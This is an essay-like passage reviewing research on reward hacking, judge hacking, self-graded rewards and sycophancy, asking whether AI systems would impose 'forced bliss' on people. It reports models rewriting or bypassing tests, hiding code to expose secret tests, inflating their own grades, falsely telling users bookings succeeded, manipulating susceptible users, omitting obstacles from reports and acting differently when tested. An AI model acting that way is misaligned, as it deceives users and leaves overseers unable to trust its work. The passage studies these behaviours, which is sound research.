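Mathematics is convenient for checking this because researchers know the right answers and can hide them from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller, weaker model judged its answer correct. The reward kept rising after the share of correct answers began to fall. When they weakened the judge further, the share of correct answers began to fall sooner.

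*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used much smaller models and school arithmetic. In one run, the judge's approval of a model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With another judge, of only 1 billion parameters, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. One of the wrong answers that passed was to a problem about three people who had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution set out each step clearly and correctly, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge that approved it had 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the model it was judging.

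Wang found that, within each family of models, training fooled the larger judge less. But judges of similar size from different families varied a great deal. One judge with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, and another of that size went from 27% to 89%.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a strong language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Judges that scored without reasoning failed in the way Gao and his colleagues had described. The gold judge gave very high ratings to models trained with judges that reasoned first. But when Liu and colleagues read these models' answers, they found that the high ratings came from a systematic kind of deceptive answer. Such answers also fooled GPT-4.1 when it was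 the judge on a public benchmark, where a small model scored higher than several leading ones in creative writing.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking in experiments on story writing. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved shortly before the end of its training was a better trainer than the final version, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

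Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers trained their judges. Liu and colleagues had theirs learn from the gold judge's reasoning, which they found essential, while Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for correct verdicts. Both teams also relied on a language model to judge the results. In one of the runs that Raychev and colleagues checked, 94% of the stories by a highly rated writer had the same opening line. They also had a different model compare some of the best stories from each kind of training. It picked the story from training with judges that answered straight away 42 times out of 80, about what would be expected by chance.

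These experiments show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how accurate it will remain when a system is trained against it. The case that language models would protect against forced bliss rests mostly on fixed tests, such as the polls about the experience machine. However, none of the experiments is about wireheading, and none of the judges is close in capability to the best models of late 2026.

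### Searching less

A developer could optimize less. In the table above, choosing the best of 10 answers gives 72% of the largest possible improvement, and choosing the best of 100 gives 94%, so stopping early sacrifices little improvement. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a program keeps trying until its answer passes an imperfect test, the best number of attempts is often below 10.

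This works well against forced bliss when the developer controls the search. If a planner considers only ten descriptions of forced bliss, the judge in the earlier example has about a 0.1% chance of approving at least one of them. Choosing at random among approved plans also helps, as long as few of them are bad.

It is hard to know when to stop training. Kenton and his colleagues could see when accuracy began to fall because they had the correct answers to their mathematics problems. They point out that without such answers, nobody can identify the best moment to stop. Nobody has a set of correct answers about human lives, but a developer worried only about forced bliss could stop well before the likely peak and accept a smaller benefit. Limiting the search also does not prevent a plan from fooling the judge on the first attempt.

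### Several judges, and judges that keep up

If three judges each wrongly approve one description in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly approve a given description is one in a trillion. Among 100,000 descriptions, the chance that they all wrongly approve at least one is about one in ten million.

Judges with similar training will not be that independent. Suppose that half of the descriptions that fool the first judge also fool the other two. Five of the original ten would then fool all three judges, and a planner with a pleasure meter needs only one. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in the title of a 2023 paper, cited in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

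*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) traces the judges' common weakness to seeing only a finished answer and having to decide whether it looks right. According to the paper, neither a bigger judge nor a more varied set of judges makes the supervision trustworthy in that situation. It proposes that a judge work out its own answer before using the one it has been given. A judge of plans could similarly predict from the technical details what would happen to the people involved, and only then read the planner's summary. That would catch many euphemisms, but not a plan whose technical details were missing or false.

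Judges can also improve as the system does. Developers could collect ratings of the system's latest answers, including the strange new ones, and retrain the judge on them. If they do this k times at equal intervals, Gao and his colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by βd ln k, assuming α and β stay the same. With β = 0.2 and d = 10, every doubling of k adds about 1.4 to the score, so going from 8 rounds to 16 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing.

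Retraining the judge should work quite well for a chatbot that has started to recommend permanent sedation under a pleasant name. Somebody notices and marks the answers as bad, and the next judge is trained to score them low. Retraining is much less useful against a single plan that changes everybody's brain, because there may be no later round in which to correct it, and the plan might already have made the raters approve of it.

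Kenton and colleagues tried debate, where a critic argues against each solution before the judge decides. The same model writes the solutions and the criticism, so the critic improves along with the solver. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer dropped away after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the last two.

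This way of improving the judge seems to me the best suited to catching plans for forced bliss. A critic that knew what the plan involved could point out that the "treatment for lasting happiness" was a set of electrodes and that nobody had agreed to it, and a judge with ordinary knowledge of human values would need little more to reject the plan. But the critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did better than the other methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the system under supervision grew stronger.

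### Recognizing a cat and drawing the most cat-like picture

All these replies try to make a judge safer to optimize against. Joe Carlsmith would rather not need a judge that stays reliable under extreme optimization. He accepts that if an AI's long-term goals are even slightly wrong and it optimizes for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he doesn't think developers should build AIs with such goals. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take certain actions while doing so.

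He compares two tasks for an AI that has learned what cats look like. One is to say whether an unusual photograph shows a cat, and the other is to produce the most cat-like image possible. An AI whose idea of a cat differs a little from ours could do very well at the first task and still produce something bizarre at the second, because there it searches for the image that best fits its own idea. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, especially on pictures designed to fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many practical uses.

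Carlsmith thinks refusing to do something is more like recognizing a cat. An honest person checks that what they are about to do is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. That AI will still behave well in a new situation if the two match there. He says there are arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster, but he hasn't seen comparable arguments about slightly wrong refusals.

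Forced bliss looks like a favourable case for this view. Suppose an AI disagrees with us about whether somebody who clicks through a long form without reading it has consented to a treatment. As long as the AI knows that a person who has said no has not consented, it will still leave her alone. It would not need the correct theory of well-being, and it would not matter if it thought her refusal came from status quo bias. The AI is also checking its own plan, which it presumably understands, so there is no separate planner that could mislead it by describing the electrodes in pleasant terms.

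The numbers are also encouraging if nothing is searching for mistakes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the plans that occur to an AI involves forced bliss, and that the AI fails to recognize one in 10,000 of those. It would then go ahead with forced bliss once in ten million plans. The judge in the search example was just as accurate, but it failed nearly every time because the planner was optimizing for the outcome the judge was meant to prevent.

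The argument is also weakest here. If the same AI has a strong goal of raising people's pleasure, the clicked form is no longer an odd case, because the AI will plan to get everybody to click the form and then give them the electrodes. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. He thinks the problem is worst when an AI has many ways of getting what it wants, so he would limit those as well. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about superintelligence. He doesn't favour absolute prohibitions. A refusal must be strong enough to outweigh the AI's other aims, but not so strong that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful.

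His argument also doesn't cover an AI that only pretends to accept its limits during training, a possibility he says worries him very much. He considers it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful AIs with strange, poorly understood motives to follow instructions safely, though he thinks it could work.

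## Whether trained models act on the values they can state

Carlsmith's proposal depends on an AI refraining from an action once it recognizes that people would object. Researchers have mostly looked for this behavior in programming tasks, because they can read the code to see how a model got its score. A common failure is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, someone who asks a model to make a program pass its tests wants a working program, but the model can rewrite the tests instead.

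### Ten answers of "no"

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which concentrates on OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to check o3's against. o3's program found that stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the running time, so the program appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast.

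After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. Misunderstanding the user's intention may explain the cheating on those tasks, but not on the graphics task.

An answer given afterwards might only show hindsight. METR could partly check this because OpenAI ran a METR classifier on o3's reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and sent METR the 15 most suspicious examples, plus 10 picked at random from the rest. In the suspicious examples, o3 had reasoned about the shortcut much as its output described it. So o3 planned the shortcuts, but that doesn't quite show it noticed that the user would object.

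METR tried four additions to the instructions for another task, with 20 runs of each. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. These reminders should have helped if o3 had simply lost sight of what the user wanted. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. METR also expects that o3 could tell the story was contrived.

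METR paid people more for higher scores on its tasks, yet it knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. This comparison makes o3 look slightly worse than it should, because people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally caught them doing.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, at roughly 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects the difference was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Presumably o3 understood its users about equally well in both collections, but it was much less likely to do what they wanted when a shortcut was easy to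 see.

In the earlier notation, o3 had a good V but sometimes didn't act on it. It gained nothing by cheating in METR's tests, which gave it no reward. METR's explanation is that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where high scores earned reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. If that is right, a language model could develop a habit of raising some happiness score in the same way, without anyone programming that goal into it.

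### Eleven hours or 270

By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements, the 50% time horizon, unreliable. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

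| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails at three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if METR leaves out the five cheating attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at those tasks.

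METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless found something reassuring here. The misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and OpenAI had avoided training the model's written reasoning to look good, so METR thought that worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, in case that model had learned to evade detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

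### When the honest route fails

Some of the clearest ways to test for cheating use tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes one set of these tasks, ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the written specification. A model can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule, so any model with a perfect score must have cheated.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal state that comes before cheating on tasks like these. They used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of activity associated with a task going badly. In the three models they studied, this pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it rose over the turns before a cheat. When they weakened it moderately in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the model cheated less.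 Weakening patterns for desperation or the impossibility of the task reduced cheating less.

This seems to explain how a model could know the rules throughout but follow them only while the honest route appears to be working. It doesn't explain every model, however. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern differed between runs that cheated and runs that succeeded honestly, but it did not distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

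The experiment also illustrates a difficulty with a test proposed earlier, in which researchers would suppress a model's representation of "people would hate this" and see whether it then chose electrodes. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues weakened the badness pattern too much, the model began to read failing tests as passing, so they had changed how it interpreted its situation as well as how it responded. Researchers running the electrode test would have to rule out a similar side effect.

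In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing tricks for cheating on coding tests, then trained it in some of the company's own coding environments where the tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the training instructions said the tricks were acceptable, the model still used them, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

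Permission had an effect even though the rewarded behaviour was the same in both cases. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission broke this association. If so, the model's knowledge of human values did influence its behaviour, but made it worse. A model that had learned to override people's wishes in small matters might similarly become more willing to override them in large ones, though nobody has shown this for forced bliss.

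### Paying a model by its own grades

In METR's tests, the models' statements about their conduct were often accurate. Reward can also corrupt the statements. David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting tested this in their study of reward tampering, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and took one of three forms:

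- The model answered, and its reward depended on the true quality of the answer.
- The model answered and graded itself, but its reward still depended on the true quality.
- The model answered and graded itself, and the grade was its reward.

In the last arrangement, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the model can always give itself a 1. If honest grading would earn it 0.2 on average, it loses an average of 0.8 in each round it grades honestly. Giving itself a 1 doesn't reduce its later rewards, because it can do the same next time, so a system that maximizes reward should give itself a 1 in every round.

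When Llama's self-grades determined its reward on summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward was based on true quality, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 in the first case and by 0.55 in the second. The 0.55 gap is hard to interpret because accuracy here measured how many words a summary shared with a reference version, and a decent summary can score low on that. But both cases used the same instructions and the same measure, so the 0.37 difference between the gaps does indicate the effect of letting self-grades determine the reward.

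Grade inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral learned to inflate its grades on arithmetic while still getting about 75% of its answers right.

Both models are small, and raising a number is about the simplest form of tampering. The result still matters for proposals that make a model's judgement of good and bad the goal. If a system earned reward whenever it declared that people were flourishing, training could teach it to declare this more often without making anyone better off. Whether people are flourishing is also at least as ambiguous as whether a summary is good. Africa and Ting found that keeping the grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation, so developers have a fairly simple precaution. A more capable model might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developer releases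 it.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Surveys often find a gap between what people say they value and what they do, and several teams have looked for the same gap in language models. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested models on 56 values, including honesty, wealth and choosing one's own goals, in 132 settings. Each setting paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. For each of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting, a model first rated how far it agreed with the value, then separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question.

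The seven models' actions conflicted with their stated values in 14% to 19% of cases. Shen and colleagues call the misalignment substantial, but a model that agreed with three-quarters of the values and acted on a random three-quarters of them would have conflicted in 37.5% of cases.

GPT-3.5-turbo looks worse when its mismatches are examined. In 1,385 of the 1,421, it stated disagreement with a value and then selected the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly erred the other way, stating agreement with a value and then selecting the action that went against it.

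Some of these conflicts may not be real. One model's stated values included loyalty, but it chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, as many loyal people would. Faulty examples could also account for a fair number of the mismatches, since the actions were machine-written and annotators judged only 88% of a sample correct.

Two of the values with large gaps in GPT-4o-mini, being independent and choosing one's own goals, are relevant to forced bliss. The gap for choosing one's own goals was the largest of all 56 values in the Philippines but small in the United States. A developer who tested a model only in a country where it respected people's choices would not discover that it failed to do so elsewhere. But one of the researchers sorted 7,106 mismatches by the risk they posed and put only 42 in the category for violations of autonomy.

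*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models with people on a larger set of scenarios. For both, answers to a standard values questionnaire were only modestly related to choices in the scenarios. This gap therefore doesn't suggest that a model lacks values in some way that people don't. But it does make the questionnaire a poor guide to what either will do, and the polls about the experience machine were shorter and simpler than the questionnaire.

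*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether reasoning before acting would make models follow their stated values. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated values, reasoned about them and then wrote dialogue. The dialogue still departed from the stated values. Having a separate system check and rewrite the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning, which is mildly encouraging for designs in which one model reviews another's plans.

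In all three of these studies, the "action" is a choice or a piece of writing. *Lumen-bench* (2026) comes closer to real conduct by giving models software tools. In 8.57% of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, the judge found a harmful action together with words of refusal or ethical objection. In Anna's clinic, such a model might write that it could not switch on her device without consent but send the command to switch it on in the same reply, and a researcher who read only the words would record a refusal.

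Llama-4-Scout did this in 137 of its 272 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they could not contradict themselves. The 8.57% figure covers only cases in which a model made such a call, so it greatly overstates how often models contradict themselves in general. The percentages also rely on labels from a model acting as judge, which may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

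### Models that cheat much less

Models usually do what people evidently mean. Even o3 had no detected reward hack in more than 99% of its HCAST runs. In newer models, developers have also greatly reduced cheating on the harder tests.

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public comparison of models (Gray Swan, 2026). It says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private work for AI developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

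Gray Swan did not report asking the models whether cheating was wrong, but it would be surprising if Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't know. The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% is therefore good evidence that knowing human values is not enough to make a model act on them, and that training can bring its conduct much closer to the values it knows. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from experiments in simple simulated worlds that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimizing proxies with capable models, not an accident of particular training choices. The incentive to cheat may well be structural, but how often a model cheats seems to depend a lot on how its developer trained it.

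Anthropic reports a similar improvement in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which says the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated situations and is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* puts the reduction at 85% compared with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in about 2,000 scenarios. The tests included impossible tasks, the kind on which earlier models cheated.

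Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The card gives this low rating even though it also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic ran it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products.

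The rating also covers more than the model's values. In the *Risk Report* (2026), on which the card relies, Anthropic argues partly that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and partly that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. A model could ignore one patient's refusal without affecting this kind of rating. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, criticizes other parts of the company's assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's next model, but tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low.

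OpenAI's recent record is more mixed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The same month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Incidents it had earlier shared with METR included attempts to get round restrictions.

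GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released, had the lowest cheating rate in iAfrica's account, at 0.8%. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So a model can do very well on one kind of honesty while getting worse at another. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being tested. Its low cheating rate may partly reflect that awareness, in which case the model would cheat more often in ordinary use, but there is no published figure for how much more.

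### From coding tests to people

None of these studies shows a model choosing bliss for people, and there are reasons to expect models to behave better in that situation than in a coding test. Rewriting a test is a small offence, and METR allows that models may see its tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge. Human writing condemns wiring up an unwilling person much more strongly. Developers have also rewarded models for passing coding tests on a huge scale, whereas no developer is known to reward a model for the pleasure that people feel. (Training on users' approval is the nearest thing to it, and needs separate treatment.)

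A model's ability to describe correctly what people want is weak evidence of what it will do once it has a score to raise and an easy way to raise it. The evidence is weakest when honest methods are failing. A happiness maximizer would often face this situation, because improving people's lives is slow and difficult, while electrodes in their brains would work immediately.

Researchers could test this directly by putting a model in charge of a simulated care home with 20 residents, where it arranges visits, outings, meals and medicines. Each evening, the residents rate how content they are from 0 to 10, and a display shows the ratings. Ordinary improvements slowly raise the average from 6 to 7, and some fail. A strong sedative raises it to 10 overnight, but the residents have refused it, as recorded in their notes. In half the runs, the model is instructed to raise the average. In the other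 half, the display is still there, but the model is instructed only to look after the residents.

After each run, the researchers would ask the model whether the residents would have agreed to what it did. Suppose it sedated somebody against their wishes in 1% of runs without a target and 15% of runs with one, and correctly said in nearly all of these cases that the resident would object. The model would then be pursuing the target despite knowing that residents would object, much as o3 seems to have pursued high scores in METR's tests despite what it knew. If the rate stayed at 1% with the target, the optimists would have evidence from the model's conduct as well as from models' stated refusals.

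Testing only finished models could understate the risk. The habit o3 showed on METR's tasks came from training on similar tasks, and a model never rewarded for contentment might not use the sedative. The researchers would therefore also need to train a copy of the model on the care-home score and then repeat the test.

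## When systems are trained to please their users

User approval is the closest thing in ordinary use to the care-home score. OpenAI trained a model partly on this approval, and in April 2025 had to withdraw the model within days because the model had become too eager to please. Training on approval rewards a model for favorable reactions, which it can get by helping users or just by saying what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

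### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Chat products let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can use these ratings as reward in post-training. Users then rate the updated model's replies, and the developer trains it again.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday, and asks whether he was right. A candid reply suggests that he call her, while a flattering one praises him for protecting his boundaries. To use invented numbers, the candid reply scores 7 and the flattering one 5 on the developer's main reward, which covers qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. On a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they score 4 and 9. Which reply scores higher overall depends on how much weight the user ratings receive.

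| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Flattery earns the higher reward once the weight passes 2/7, or about 0.29. The model may be able to explain why flattery would do this man no good, but the reward does not depend on that explanation, just as the happiness maximizer's choice did not depend on its prediction of people's judgement. Knowing people well even helps a model flatter them, because it can predict which compliments each person will believe.

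A small advantage can also build up over rounds of training. If 10% of replies are flattering at first and each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, about 46% are flattering after five rounds and 87% after ten. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of this sort of reward.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

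About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the new version uncritically praised almost any idea, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

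OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separated the effect of the feedback reward from that of the other changes.

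OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and how much people use the product, so they are poorly suited to detecting a model that has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

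OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but this rule influenced the model less than the rewards did. A copy of the company's first statement, hosted on Longterm Wiki, links to a section on avoiding sycophancy in a version of the Spec dated 11 April, two weeks before the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead.

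### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tried an extreme version of the same training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Some of these users were tempted by drugs or violence, talked to the model as if it were a therapist, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them. The model began to encourage these users within a few rounds of training.

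Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues tried making only 2% of the users susceptible. A short description of each user hinted at whether they were gullible and dependent on the therapist or able to make their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to give the others sensible advice. This earns the highest reward because each group gets replies it rates well. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

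Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In another set of conversations, the model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking system failed. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

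Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it almost never led the model to give better advice. The model could still use the language of human values, but used it to defend what training had rewarded. (Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, as the researchers point out.)

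All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made some of them reward harmful replies. The experiment shows what training can do if even a few people respond like that, but not how many real people do. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after training.

### How much models flatter, and what it does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the best-known measurements in *Science*, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and Cheng and colleagues chose only cases in which the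 forum had decided they had. The models took the user's side in 51% of these cases.

In one case, somebody had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted the lack of bins. A useful further test would be to tell a model that a neighbour had done this. If it blamed the neighbour but excused the user, it would evidently know the rule and be ignoring it to please the user.

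The 49% figure depends on whom the researchers compare the models with. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend, and people expect different things from a friend, an editor and an impartial adviser. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to Meng, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect.

They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one whose replies were critical of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These participants still rated the model's replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Part of the difference between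 the groups may come from the other model's criticism, not from the flattery.

Users are also bad at noticing flattery. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied in calm, rather academic language that he seemed to genuinely want to understand their relationship.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral model for comparison and followed people for longer. Their main study divided 1,364 Americans between a sycophantic model, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. People who used the sycophantic model felt better after talking to it and felt understood by it. But at the end they rated their satisfaction with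 their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral model.

The effect is small. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group. The two groups did not differ in general mood or in how much time they spent with other people. The study used an instructed version of GPT-4o and chose topics where flattery could do harm, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller. It could also grow over months or years, which nobody has yet measured in this way.

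In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of model without labels and asked which they would like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. They chose it mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful. This counts against one of OpenAI's remedies, which was to let users choose among several personalities.

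Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a related way of pleasing people. They adjusted a model's internal activity to increase or decrease its tendency to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and confiding in the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

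In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less.

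These results make approval-trained chatbots look less like happiness maximizers in one respect, since they are not very good at producing happiness. On this evidence, a system that maximized people's pleasure over several weeks would have little reason to flatter them and would look for something that worked better.

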